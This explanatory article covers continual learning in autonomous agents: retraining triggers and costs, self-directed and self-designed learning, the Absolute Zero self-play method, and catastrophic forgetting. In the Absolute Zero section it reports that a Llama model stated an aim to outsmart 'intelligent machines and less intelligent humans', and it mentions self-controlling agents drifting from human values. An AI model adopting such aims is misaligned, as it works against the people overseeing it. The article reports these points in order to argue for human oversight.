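# Continual learning in autonomous agents: learning built into the agent versus training started from outside

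## What it means for an agent to learn continually

Continual learning, also called lifelong learning, is learning that goes on throughout a system's working life and has to keep earlier abilities while adding new ones. Humans and animals learn this way, but most AI systems do so only in a limited way. Developers train a system, stop the training and release it, and the network at its core doesn't change with what the system encounters afterwards. This gap matters most for AI agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little human oversight, because an agent that works for months in one company keeps encountering things its training didn't cover.

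Suppose a team of programmers adopts a software library that came out after their coding assistant's training ended. The assistant calls functions that the library does not have, and a programmer corrects it. The company behind the assistant might collect such failures and train a new version some months later. Alternatively, the assistant might write itself a note about the library and read it the next time, or adjust its own network a little after each correction. Any of these can result in an assistant that uses the library properly, but they differ in what changes, how soon, and who decides.

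### Weights, rewards and policies

The assistant runs on a neural network. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes such a network as layers of simple processing units, loosely inspired by neurons. Each connection between units has a numerical strength, called a weight. The weights store what the network has learned.

Developers set the weights by gradient descent. They first choose a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's output is on some examples. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and its loss is high when it gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. The gradient of the loss shows, for every weight, which way a small change would move the loss. The training program then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats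 this many times:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\nabla L$ for the gradient and $\eta$ for the step size. One step on the programmer's correction would make the right function name somewhat more probable. Because many unrelated outputs depend on the same weights, the step would also shift their probabilities, which is how forgetting starts.

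Three more terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies learning by trial and error. A reward is a number that scores what happened, for instance 1 if the assistant's code passes its tests and 0 if it fails. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. An agent is whatever acts: Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a function from the whole history of actions and observations to probabilities for the next action, and see no real difference between an agent and a policy. For the coding assistant, the actions are the text it writes and the commands it runs, and the observations are files, error messages and the programmers' replies. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, describe the usual aim as finding the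 policy with the highest expected value of

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^T r_T$$

where $r_0$ is the reward at the first step, $r_1$ the reward at the next, and so on up to step $T$. The factor $\gamma$ is below 1 and makes later rewards count for less.

Anyone who lets a policy change will want to know how far it has moved. The usual measure is the KL divergence between the old and the new probabilities. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ it is

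$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. For example, if the assistant used to choose a wrong function name with probability 0.9 and the right one with probability 0.1, and after an update chooses each half the time, the divergence of the new behaviour from the old is about 0.51. Swapping the two distributions gives about 0.37, so the order matters. The divergence measures the size of a change but not whether the change was an improvement.

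### How developers train and release a model

A language model goes through several stages before anyone uses it. In pre-training, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers train the network on billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model through further gradient descent on a smaller, chosen set of examples and through reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that a program can check, as in mathematics and code. Developers typically alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specification. They then build a system around it. For an agent, this system includes tools such as a memory, a web browser or a computer interface, and scaffolding, the code that connects these tools to the model.

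At release, the company deploys one saved copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, and the model is frozen from then on. Companies do change their models later, but *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes these changes as discrete, controlled phases. A company might gather feedback, fine-tune a new version, evaluate it and only then deploy it. Meanwhile, the model that users talk to is not learning. This has the advantage that users get the same model the testers examined, but the assistant used by the team with the new library can repeat the same mistake in every new session until the next version arrives.

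### Intrinsic learning and externally triggered training

Dupoux and his co-authors object to this division of labour. A toddler with a new toy chooses when to try it, when to watch another child and when to listen to an adult. In AI, engineers make the corresponding choices by collecting and curating the data, designing a loss or reward for each part of the system, and setting the order of the training stages. Dupoux and his co-authors argue that learning is "outsourced" to human experts when it should be an "intrinsic" capability of the system, and they sketch an architecture that would make it one. They also say that deployed models learn essentially nothing. This is true of the weights of a frozen model, but an assistant that keeps notes can still learn through them.

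*Intrinsic learning* is learning that the agent's own design starts and directs while the agent works. *Externally triggered training* is training that people or a schedule start from outside the agent, which then receives a new version of its model. Few systems fit entirely in one category. Where a system falls depends on what starts an update, who chooses the data, who sets the objective, and who accepts the result. For the coding assistant, the answers might be as follows.

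| | Retrained months later | Writes itself a note | Adjusts its weights after each correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the update? | The company's release plan | The assistant, when it meets something worth keeping | Each correction, automatically |
| Who chooses the data? | Company staff, from many users' sessions | The assistant | The programmer, by correcting some things and letting others pass |
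| Who sets the objective? | The company | The company, with a general instruction to keep useful notes | The company, which fixed the loss in advance |
| Who accepts the result? | The company, after tests | Usually nobody, though the programmer can read and delete the note | Nobody, unless the design includes a check |

The company sets the objective in every column, even where the assistant learns with nobody watching. Intrinsic learning is therefore still designed by engineers, who write the learning rule that the agent then runs without them.

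Each answer can also change without the others. If the programmer has to approve every note, the assistant still starts the update and picks its content, but a person accepts the result. If the programmer tells the assistant to write something down, a person starts the update and the assistant only chooses the wording. If an agent's weights are updated every night on examples it picked during the day, the agent counts as intrinsic on data and external on timing.

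The answers can be mixed, as they are for two models of the code editor Cursor. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Javed, who founded Oak Lab with Sutton to build agents that learn from their own experience, counts these models as examples of continual learning because their weights change in response to use. As he understands the method, Cursor collects data from thousands or even millions of users and makes one update from the whole batch. The experience comes from real work, but the company gathers it and makes the update, and no single user decides what the model learns. Javed objects that he wants to teach something specific to his own copy, without competing with 100,000 other people over what to teach it. By the four questions, Cursor's models are closer to external training than his label suggests.

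### What can change inside an agent

Learning can alter any part of an agent, not just its weights. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) divides an agent into model, context, tools and architecture. The context is the text the model receives as input while it works: instructions, the conversation so far, and the files it has opened. Stored memory enters the context only when the agent retrieves it. The architecture is the program around the model, which determines, for example, when the agent plans and when it runs tests. An agent can sometimes write its own tools.

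Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, sort the possibilities into three levels according to where the adaptation takes place.

In-context learning lasts for one session. The programmer's correction stays in the context, so the assistant uses the right function for the rest of the afternoon, but the next morning it starts a new session without the correction.

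In storage-based learning, the system writes information outside the model and can find it in later sessions. Examples include the note about the library, the memory features of chatbots, and files of reusable instructions called skills. The model's weights stay fixed, so an agent can learn even with a frozen model.

At the remaining level, the system's parameters change in response to experience. Pacchiardi et al. call this parameter-based learning. It is ordinarily weight-based learning, in which the weights change, but the term also covers changes to the agent's architecture, such as how its component models connect.

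A real system can combine all three levels, and it can learn separately for each user or centrally for everyone. The retrained assistant fits none of these levels. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude new releases and one-off fine-tuning because these lack continuous and autonomous adaptation.

They express the difference from a frozen system in terms of an internal state $z_{s,t}$, which the system has after turn $t$ of session $s$ and which may include past inputs, memories and weights. The system's answer to an input $x$ comes from the distribution $p(\cdot \mid z_{s,t}, x)$. In a system that learns at none of the three levels, the state stays at its starting value $z_{0,0}$, so the same question has the same distribution of answers for every user on every day. If the state changes, two teams that installed the same assistant on the same morning can have assistants that behave differently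 by the end of the month. A test at release describes only the shared starting point, so these researchers want evaluation to track a system as its state changes.

### Where the idea came from

The idea is much older than language models. Ring's 1994 doctoral dissertation at the University of Texas, *Continual Learning in Reinforcement Environments*, defined continual learning as the constant development of complex behaviours "with no final end in mind". Ring built an agent called CHILD that learned hierarchically, adding new units to its network so that existing skills could become parts of more complicated ones. It solved tasks by trial and error, then applied its skills to similar but harder tasks, which it learned even faster.

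Trial and error on a physical robot is slow, and researchers had mostly studied each task by itself. In *Lifelong Robot Learning*, Thrun and Mitchell (1995) argued that a robot facing many tasks over its lifetime can learn what stays the same across them and so needs less experimentation for the next one. They tried two versions of the approach on a HERO-2000 mobile robot, which had to navigate unknown indoor environments and to find and fetch an object.

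When deep networks revived interest in continual learning, the focus shifted towards reducing forgetting. In *Rethinking Continual Learning for Autonomous Agents and Robots*, Parisi and Kanan (2019) observed that the vast majority of continual learning models pursued this aim on simplified classification tasks. Researchers often trained these models on isolated examples, or on examples in random order. An agent in the world receives a continuous and often uncertain stream of information, and Parisi and Kanan wanted more work on what would help it learn under those conditions, such as ordering tasks sensibly by difficulty, transferring skills between tasks, and using curiosity to generate goals.

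*Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang et al., 2026) describes the standard problem of that period. A model meets a sequence of tasks. At each step it has to fit the current task and keep its total loss over all the tasks so far low, with no access or only restricted access to data from the earlier ones. The paper identifies three assumptions in this set-up that researchers rarely stated: learning happens in a training stage before deployment, the weights hold what the model has learned, and gradient descent on data from outside produces the changes. Recent work has loosened all three. Systems now adapt during use, keep what they learn in memories and skill files, and sometimes improve without gradients.

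### Where definitions disagree

Because of this history, "continual learning" has several meanings. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) gives two definitions. For neural networks, continual learning means adapting the weights to a sequence of tasks or to changing data. For agents built on language models, it means using experience and feedback to make lasting updates to the weights, to what surrounds the model, or to both. The note about the library counts as continual learning only under the agent definition. An article in Lawfare, which covers law and national security, uses the term more narrowly, for a model that updates its encoded information after its initial training based on what it encounters in use. Pacchiardi and his colleagues define the term more broadly than either source, including learning that is lost when the session ends.

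Definitions also differ on whether repeated retraining counts as continual learning. A company that fine-tunes its model on successive batches of new material faces exactly the classical problem that Hou and colleagues describe, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls such updates "continual fine-tuning". Under definitions based on autonomous adaptation during use, however, the same model does not learn continually.

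Abel and his co-authors, who credit Ring's thesis with the first exploration of continual reinforcement learning, define it as a problem in which the best agents never stop learning. Go is not such a problem, because an agent that has mastered it can stop learning and lose nothing. They describe learning as switching among a set of fixed behaviours, and an agent learns continually if it never settles on one of them for good. They also prove that any given agent can be described using infinitely many such sets, which matters for the dispute over whether an assistant with frozen weights learns by updating a file of notes. If each fixed behaviour consists of one setting of the weights and one version of the file, the assistant keeps switching behaviours as the file changes, so it keeps learning. If each consists of one setting of the weights and the habit of writing and consulting notes, the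 assistant has had the same fixed behaviour since its release, so it is not learning. People who agree on every fact about the assistant can therefore disagree about whether it learns continually, because they describe it using different sets of behaviours.

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, thinks the word "continual" in "continual learning" is superfluous. "All learning is continual," he told Sequoia Capital's interviewers, and a field would need a separate name for ordinary learning only if it had come to treat learning as a special phase. In the interview *Richard Sutton*, he told Dwarkesh Patel that "continually" means during normal interaction with the world. Patel objected that a language model can notice an error and change its approach within a single problem, but this did not persuade Sutton. When Sequoia Capital's interviewers pointed to assistants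 that store memories about their users, he replied, "Their weights never change." Training the weights produced a language model's concepts, and he sees no sense in letting that happen only once. In his view, an assistant with notes on a software library can look up the right function, but its network has formed no new concept from months of work with the library.

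## Who starts and steers the learning

To keep a frozen model useful, engineers monitor it, decide when to retrain it, select data, train a new version, test it and release it. An agent that learns on its own must do much of this work internally, including detecting its failures and choosing what to learn from.

### The retraining pipeline

Suppose a bank uses a model to flag fraudulent payments. Staff monitor the model so that a decline in its performance doesn't go unnoticed. They record its inputs and predictions, and compare the predictions with the correct answers, called labels, as these arrive. Labels are expensive when an investigator has to produce them, and they can arrive late. The bank may learn that a payment was fraudulent only weeks afterwards, and a lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults.

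The trigger determines when the bank trains a new model. A fixed date is predictable and needs no tuning, but it ignores whether anything has changed. Waiting for a certain volume of new data guards against training on too few examples, but it keeps a stale model in use when data comes in slowly. A fall in accuracy is direct evidence of harm, but measuring it requires labels, and a chance run of errors can look like a real decline. Detecting a shift in the inputs requires no labels and can give an early warning, but inputs can shift without making the model worse. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, found this in a set of 590,000 card transactions, where 190 of 428 input features had clearly shifted by the second half of the data but accuracy had not consistently fallen.

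Dasari then compared retraining triggers in 3,933 simulated runs with a simple linear classifier, on artificial data, network-intrusion records and loan defaults. Most runs allowed 5, 10 or 20 retrainings. One policy retrained after a fixed number of examples, so the simulation did not distinguish triggers based on date from those based on data volume. Another retrained when the recent error rate passed a threshold. The third used ADWIN, a statistical test that compares older with newer errors and reports a change when their averages differ by more than chance would explain. On the artificial data, average accuracy after the data changed was as follows.

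| Trigger | Model frozen between retrainings | Model also learns from each example |
|---|---|---|
| Regular intervals | 65.8% | 77.1% |
| Error above a threshold | 61.1% | 77.2% |
| Change detected by ADWIN | 58.1% | 77.2% |
| No retraining | 50.5% | 77.4% |

With a frozen model, retraining on a plain schedule worked best. The error threshold used 66 to 77% of its retrainings on noise before the change, and ADWIN mostly missed gradual changes. After an abrupt change, the threshold policy's accuracy was 49.3% with short pipeline delays and 71.7% with long ones, because a retraining already under way blocked some false alarms. The threshold and ADWIN outperformed the schedule only when the data kept alternating between two states, and that lead was not statistically reliable.

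An experiment in *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (2021) had the opposite result. In a synthetic environment where a model drifted over time, retraining in response to errors gave a clearly better balance of cost and accuracy than retraining at regular intervals. One likely reason for the difference is that Dasari capped the number of retrainings, so an early false alarm used up one that the model would need later. Neither simulation shows which trigger is best in general.

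The price of retraining matters too. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) treats the decision as a choice between the losses from a stale model and the resources spent on a fresh one. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, write the total cost over $T$ periods as

$$C = eN\left(\alpha R + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon_t\right)$$

where $e$ is the cost of one mistake, $N$ the number of predictions per period, $R$ the number of retrainings and $\epsilon_t$ the expected error rate in period $t$ of whichever model is then in use. The ratio $\alpha$ gives the relative price of retraining. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, one retraining costs as much as getting half of a period's predictions wrong. They also prove a limit. If training on the next period's data changes the error rate by at most $L$, the best schedule contains at most $T - \sqrt{\alpha/L}$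 retrainings. Over 12 months, with $L$ at 0.01 and $\alpha$ at 0.5, that means no more than four. If $\alpha$ rises to 2, the bank shouldn't retrain at all.

Drift detectors don't account for the cost of retraining. On a task of predicting electricity prices, the best schedule in hindsight retrained 5.6 times on average when that cost was low and never when it was high. One version of ADWIN, a drift detector, retrained once on average in both cases. Regol and colleagues' method, which forecasts future accuracy and weighs it against the cost of retraining, retrained 2.5 times on average when the cost was low and 0.1 times when it was high.

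Once the bank has decided to retrain, its staff select the data. Careful selection keeps out wrong labels and outdated examples, but cleaning takes experts' time, and too narrow a selection can discard useful knowledge. In Dasari's loan experiment, a model that learned from each example reached 71.5% accuracy without retraining and 70.2% with regular retraining on a small store of recent loans.

Training takes computing power and time, and the old model stays in service until the new one is ready. Delay can also reduce how many retrainings happen. Dasari planned a retraining every 500 examples, but training and deployment lasted 520 examples, so every other one could not start and only about 10 of the 20 budgeted retrainings ran.

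Testing catches new versions that fix one failure but introduce another. It can account for much of the cost of an update. Regol and colleagues class high-stakes uses that need extensive validation as expensive, along with retraining large language models. Gradual release then limits how many customers encounter a fault that the tests missed, though the bank has to run two versions for a while.

The right-hand column of the table is the most relevant to who should start the learning. In those tests, the model took a small gradient step after every example, and none of the 54 comparisons between policies showed a difference large enough to matter in practice. Because the model was already learning on its own, the outside trigger was no longer needed. But Dasari used a linear model that received the correct answer immediately after each prediction. A deep network that takes a step after every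 example can lose old abilities. An agent at work also often has no correct answers to learn from, so it needs some way to tell which experiences are worth learning from.

### Systems A, B and M

Dupoux and colleagues want the agent to make the choices that engineers now make. Their architecture has two learning systems and a controller. System A learns from observation by predicting missing or future parts of its input, much as a language model does in pre-training. It works well with large amounts of data, but it has no built-in way to decide what to observe next and is poor at distinguishing causes from correlations. System B learns from action, by trial and error towards a goal. It can learn what its actions cause and discover new solutions, but it needs very many attempts.

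System A and System B can each make up for some of the other's weaknesses. System A can give System B a compact description of the situation and a model for predicting the results of actions, so that B can plan instead of trying everything. System B can collect better data for System A by moving the camera or picking up an object. Developers of language models already use both kinds of learning, but they switch between them on a fixed plan.

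System M makes the switch while the agent works. It is a policy like the ones in reinforcement learning, except that its inputs and actions concern the agent itself:

$$\pi(a^m \mid s^m)$$

The meta-state $s^m$ is a short summary of the agent's condition. It includes signals about knowledge (such as prediction error and uncertainty), signals from the body (such as energy level), and built-in alerts (such as a person looking straight at the agent). A meta-action $a^m$ opens or closes a path for data, turns learning on or off in System A or B, supplies a target or reward, or replays something from memory. System M never handles the camera images or motor commands themselves.

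For example, a household robot that has learned to open cupboards by pulling encounters one with a child-proof latch. System B pulls, and System A predicts that the door will swing open, but it stays shut. After three attempts, the prediction error is still high and the success rate is zero. A person then walks up to the cupboard. System M has a rule for this combination of signals, so it changes the mode. It stops the arm, points the camera at the person's hands, sends the images to System A with learning turned on, and stores a copy in memory.

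The person presses the latch and then pulls. System A learns that the door moves only after the latch goes down. The robot has a gripper instead of fingers, so it can't copy the movement directly and has to aim for the same result. When System A's predictions improve, System M reconnects the arm and gives System B a new target, which is to push the latch down and then open the door. System B practises, and each attempt that gets closer to the target earns a reward. At night, while the robot charges, System M can disconnect the camera and the motors and train A and B on the stored episode.

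Researchers have built parts of this, such as game-playing agents that plan with a learned model of the game, but nobody has built all of it. Dupoux and his co-authors call their design a blueprint and expect fully autonomous learners of broad scope to be decades away.

### One lifetime as a single data point

The three systems depend on one another from the start. System A needs data that B collects, B needs A's description of the world, and M needs sensible error signals from both. Dupoux and colleagues therefore propose to find a good starting state by optimising at two levels, modelled on evolution and individual development:

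$$\phi^* = \arg\min_{\phi}\; \mathcal{L}(A_0{:}A_K,\; B_0{:}B_K)$$

$$(A_0, B_0, M) = \mathrm{Init}(\phi), \qquad (A_{i+1}, B_{i+1}) = \mathrm{Update}(M, A_i, B_i, \mathrm{Env})$$

Here $\phi$ acts as a genetic code from which Init builds the newborn agent. The inner loop is the agent's life, in which M controls how A and B change over $K$ steps of contact with the environment. M has no step number because it stays the same throughout the agent's life. The function $\mathcal{L}$ scores the whole life, and the outer loop searches for the $\phi$ that gives the lowest score. People write only $\mathcal{L}$ and the environments.

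Suppose one number in $\phi$ sets how large a prediction error must be before the robot stops acting and starts to watch. The robot may receive millions of images during its life, each of which can change A or B. The threshold stays the same throughout, so the outer loop gets only one score per life for how well it worked. Testing a lower threshold takes another life, and telling a better threshold from good luck takes many more. Dupoux and colleagues estimate that the outer loop would need millions of simulated lives, each with learning from millions of data points. This requires simulators that run much faster than real time and are still realistic enough for the result to work in a kitchen.

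### Signals for choosing what to learn

System M's signals can also tell an agent what to practise when nobody assigns it a task. The simplest is prediction error. If the agent predicts that the next observation will be $\hat{s}_{t+1}$ and then observes $s_{t+1}$, it can give itself the reward

$$r_t = \lVert s_{t+1} - \hat{s}_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

so that it seeks out what it can't yet predict. A second signal is novelty, which rewards rarely visited situations. If $n(s)$ is the number of times the agent has been in situation $s$, a common choice is

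$$r(s) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n(s)}}$$

A well-known problem with maximising prediction error is that it draws a robot to noise it can't learn to predict. Suppose the robot finds a television showing static, in which each point is black (0) or white (1) at random. The best prediction for each point is 0.5, so the squared error stays at 0.25 however long the robot watches. The error for a stiff drawer might start at 0.20 and fall to 0.01 as the robot learns how the drawer moves. The robot will therefore leave the drawer and watch the static indefinitely. Counting visits doesn't help, because the same screenful of static practically never appears twice, so each one counts as new.

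Learning progress avoids this trap by rewarding the fall in error:

$$r_t = \bar{e}_{t-k} - \bar{e}_t$$

where $\bar{e}_t$ is the average error over the latest attempts and $\bar{e}_{t-k}$ the average $k$ attempts earlier. The static gives no progress, so it earns nothing. The drawer earns a reward until the robot has mastered it, and then the robot moves on. Parisi and Kanan describe a version in which the choice of task is itself a policy, with learning progress as its reward. The signal has weaknesses of its own. The agent has to spend several attempts on a task to measure progress at all, and a skill that shows no improvement for the first hundred attempts looks exactly like static.

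For tasks that an agent either solves or fails, the success rate can serve as a proxy for learning progress. In *Darwin Mobile Agent*, Beechey, Yuen and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to operate phone apps and found that it improved most on tasks where its initial success rate was low but not zero. An agent has nothing left to learn from tasks it always solves, and no successful attempts to learn from on tasks it never solves.

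### A model that sets its own exercises

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) built this idea into the training of a language model. One model both proposes exercises and solves them. Each exercise involves a program, an input and the output it produces. The solver sees part of this and has to supply the rest. In deduction, it predicts the output. In abduction, it finds an input that would give the output. In induction, it writes the program from several examples and a short description, and the program is then tested on hidden examples.

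To propose a deduction or abduction exercise, the model looks at some of its earlier ones and writes a different program with an input. For induction, it takes an existing program and writes new inputs and a description. Python runs the program, which supplies the correct answer, and rejects it if it crashes, uses forbidden packages or gives different outputs on two runs. The current model then tries the exercise several times. If $\bar{r}$ is the fraction of attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward is

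$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar{r} = 0 \text{ or } \bar{r} = 1 \\ 1 - \bar{r} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An exercise that the solver gets right half the time receives a reward of 0.5, and one that it gets right once in eight attempts receives 0.875. The formula gives the highest reward to exercises that are barely solvable, although Zhao and colleagues describe the aim as moderate difficulty. The solver receives 1 for a correct answer and loses points for wrong or badly formatted ones. Reinforcement learning then uses both rewards to update the shared weights.

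The process began with one trivial program, which returned whatever it received. On a 7-billion-weight version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 specialised in code, the training raised the average over nine coding and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4, which was 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on human-selected exercises. The mathematics average rose by 15.2 points, although every exercise was about code. Larger models gained more, with increases of 5.7 points at 3 billion weights, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. Meta's Llama 3.1, a weaker starting point, gained 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from a rival method with human-selected exercises. "Zero data" describes only this stage of training, since all these models had already learned from enormous amounts of human text and code.

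It is less clear how much the model gained from *learning* to choose. Zhao and colleagues also tested a version in which the model still wrote the exercises but was not trained to write them. With the general-purpose 7-billion-weight model, the full method raised the average score from 39.8 to 46.8. This version reached 45.4, about four fifths of the full gain. Showing the model its earlier exercises when it wrote new ones mattered more, since the average without them was 43.8.

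The researchers also report that the Llama model sometimes produced disturbing reasoning, including a stated aim to outsmart "intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They conclude that people still need to oversee such a system, even if they don't have to write its exercises.

### Should the controller learn too?

Absolute Zero is mixed on the four questions in the previous section. The researchers started the training run and set the objective, the model chose the data, and Python accepted or rejected each exercise. Learning in Absolute Zero is *self-directed*, meaning that the agent chooses its experiences but learns from them by rules the engineers fixed. In *self-designed* learning, the agent also changes those rules. It might replace the reward for proposing exercises, or decide to store a certain kind of lesson in written notes instead of its weights. People direct their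 own learning when they look for a teacher or practise a difficult passage, but they don't redesign the mechanisms that change their brains.

Liu and van der Schaar (2025) argue in *Position* that agents will have to go beyond self-direction. They use the term metacognitive learning for judging an agent's abilities, planning what and how to learn, and evaluating whether the plan worked. This learning is extrinsic when a mechanism designed by people makes these decisions and intrinsic when the agent makes them. They concede that engineers start every agent off, so they classify an agent by who controls the decisions during learning.

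They expect fixed, human-designed control to stop working well for two reasons. First, the domain may change. STaR, an early self-improvement method, trains a model on whichever of its own explanations led to correct answers. This works for problems with known answers but offers little to a robot learning fine movements. Second, the agent itself improves. If a loop relies on the agent to check its own work, and the agent gets better at producing solutions faster than it gets better at judging them, the loop gradually stops helping.

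Liu and van der Schaar's best example is Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, picks its own next task and saves each new skill as a program. It did better than versions that followed outside guidance, including a curriculum designed by experts. This supports letting an agent choose its tasks, but it is little evidence for letting an agent change how it learns, because Voyager used the same learning procedure throughout. Liu and van der Schaar themselves call for systematic studies. They favour sharing control between people and the agent, because an agent in full control could get stuck in unproductive loops or move away from human values. For instance, people could set goals and limits within which the agent manages its learning.

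Dupoux and colleagues deliberately keep System M, the controller, fixed during the agent's life. They anticipate the objection that people acquire new ways of learning, for example at school, and answer that a fixed controller can produce these too. If System M has a built-in rule to attend to pointing, eye contact and a commanding tone, and to send whatever a teacher highlights to A or B, the agent can learn from instruction. Similarly, a fixed rule that replays memories while the sensors are off lets the agent learn from imagined events. In both cases, the content of A and B grows while M stays the same. A fixed controller also gives people one definite thing to inspect and constrain, and Dupoux and colleagues suggest that safety may require this.

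Neither Liu and van der Schaar nor Dupoux and colleagues want control that people design by hand. Dupoux and colleagues would instead have an outer loop shape System M over many simulated lives. The two groups disagree about whether rules that stay fixed for a lifetime can serve an agent whose abilities and surroundings change a great deal. No experiment has settled this, partly because few agents revise their own learning methods. Beechey and colleagues describe a progression in which people first choose the tasks, judge success and manage memory, then hand these jobs to an outside model, and finally to the agent. In their own system, the agent does none of these jobs. People still select the tasks and write the rules for memory, and an outside language model judges success with about 90% accuracy.

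Making the controller learn would still leave a fixed rule. An agent that changes its learning method needs a standard for deciding whether the new method is better, and its designers supplied either that standard or an earlier one from which the agent derived it. Like the outer loop, the agent also gets little evidence. A robot can find out in a second whether a pull opened a door, but testing a new way of learning takes weeks and gives it only one result.

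## Why continued training damages a network: forgetting and loss of plasticity

A neural network that keeps training can deteriorate in two ways. In catastrophic forgetting, it abruptly loses old abilities when it learns something new. In loss of plasticity, it gradually becomes worse at learning new things. An agent that updates its own weights for months risks both, and a remedy for one doesn't necessarily help with the other.

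### Why new training overwrites old abilities

*Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes a 1989 experiment in which McCloskey and Cohen trained a small network on the 17 sums that add one to a number or a number to one, such as 4 + 1 and 1 + 4, until it got them all right. They then trained it on the sums that involve adding two. Within five rounds of the new training, the network's score on the old sums fell from 100% to 20%. After five more rounds it was 1%, and by the fifteenth the network got none right. People forget less abruptly. In an older experiment, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and their memory of these pairs faded gradually when they learned new adjectives for the same syllables.

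Researchers had expected some interference, but they had hoped it would be mild because many small weight changes might mostly cancel out in their effect on old tasks. Lack of room in the network doesn't explain the damage either. As van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024), in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, point out, the same network can learn both tasks if the training mixes their examples. The problem is the sequence. While the network trains on task B, its loss counts only the errors on B, so the gradient carries no information about task A. One small step on B changes A's loss by roughly

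$$-\eta \, \nabla L_A \cdot \nabla L_B$$

The step helps with both tasks if the two gradients point in similar directions, but makes A worse if they point in opposing directions. Nothing in ordinary gradient descent prevents this.

A network with only two weights is enough to show the effect. Let the losses be

$$L_A = (w_1 - 1)^2 + 0.01\,w_2^2, \qquad L_B = (w_1 + w_2 - 3)^2$$

Training on A ends at $(1, 0)$, where $L_A$ is zero, and training on B starts from there. B's gradient is the same for both weights, so gradient descent raises them equally and stops at $(2, 1)$. B's loss is then zero, but A's has risen to 1.01. Nearly all of that increase comes from the change in $w_1$, because A is 100 times as sensitive to $w_1$ as to $w_2$. Leaving $w_1$ alone and raising $w_2$ to 2 would also have brought B's loss to zero while raising A's to only 0.04, but nothing in B's loss favours that solution.

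### How researchers measure forgetting

Freezing a network's weights prevents forgetting but also prevents learning. The stability–plasticity dilemma is the conflict between a network's ability to keep old knowledge (stability) and its ability to acquire new knowledge (plasticity).

To see where a method stands, researchers usually train a network on $T$ tasks in sequence and test it on every task after each stage. Let $R_{i,j}$ be the accuracy on task $j$ after training on task $i$. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, define average accuracy and backward transfer as

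$$\mathrm{ACC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} R_{T,j}, \qquad \mathrm{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1} \left(R_{T,j} - R_{j,j}\right)$$

Average accuracy doesn't distinguish a network that forgets old tasks from one that fails to learn new ones. A network that scores 0% on the old task and 100% on the new one has the same average as a network with the opposite scores. Backward transfer compares the final accuracy on each task with the accuracy right after the network learned it. A negative value means forgetting, and a positive value means later training improved accuracy on earlier tasks.

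Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, compare the final accuracy with the best the network ever had on the task:

$$F_j = \max_{i<T} R_{i,j} - R_{T,j}$$

Suppose accuracy on the first of four tasks goes from 0.7 to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 as training proceeds. Backward transfer for that task is −0.2, but forgetting is 0.3, because training on the second task raised accuracy before the later tasks lowered it. Chaudhry and colleagues also define intransigence, the failure to learn new tasks, as the newest-task accuracy of a network trained on all the data together minus that of the network trained in sequence. The survey *Class-Incremental Learning* (2023) found that plain fine-tuning, with no protection for old tasks, did best on this measure, so the methods that protect old tasks learned new ones less well.

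A low score doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. French describes networks that seemed to have forgotten everything but relearned the old material very quickly, although later work found that not all forgetting is so shallow. The dispute continues over large models. Hou and colleagues cite evidence that some of the measured loss in language models is "spurious", meaning that the knowledge is still there but the model no longer applies it to the task properly. *Deep Continual Learning in the Foundation Model Era*, by Kanan, Mundt and colleagues, summarises an October 2025 seminar at which van de Ven presented contrary evidence from inside networks. The loss in a network's internal features can look small, but relative to how much the network had learned from the task, it tends to be as catastrophic as the loss in its answers. The forgetting score can also exaggerate forgetting, because,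 according to *Incremental Learning with Maximum Entropy Regularization* (2019), it includes ordinary confusion between similar classes.

### Penalties on changing important weights

Elastic weight consolidation, the best-known penalty method, slows down changes to the weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, start from the observation that a large network has many weight settings that perform equally well. There is therefore probably a good solution for B close to the one for A. To find it, they minimise

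$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2} F_i \left(\theta_i - \theta^*_{A,i}\right)^2$$

where $\theta^*_A$ is the saved solution for A, $F_i$ the importance of weight $i$ for A, and $\lambda$ the strength of the protection. The penalty works like a set of springs that pull each weight back to its old value, with stiffer springs on the more important weights.

The formula comes from treating training as a search for the most probable weights given the data. If the data for A and B are independent, Bayes' rule gives

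$$\log p(\theta \mid D_A, D_B) = \log p(D_B \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta \mid D_A) - \log p(D_B)$$

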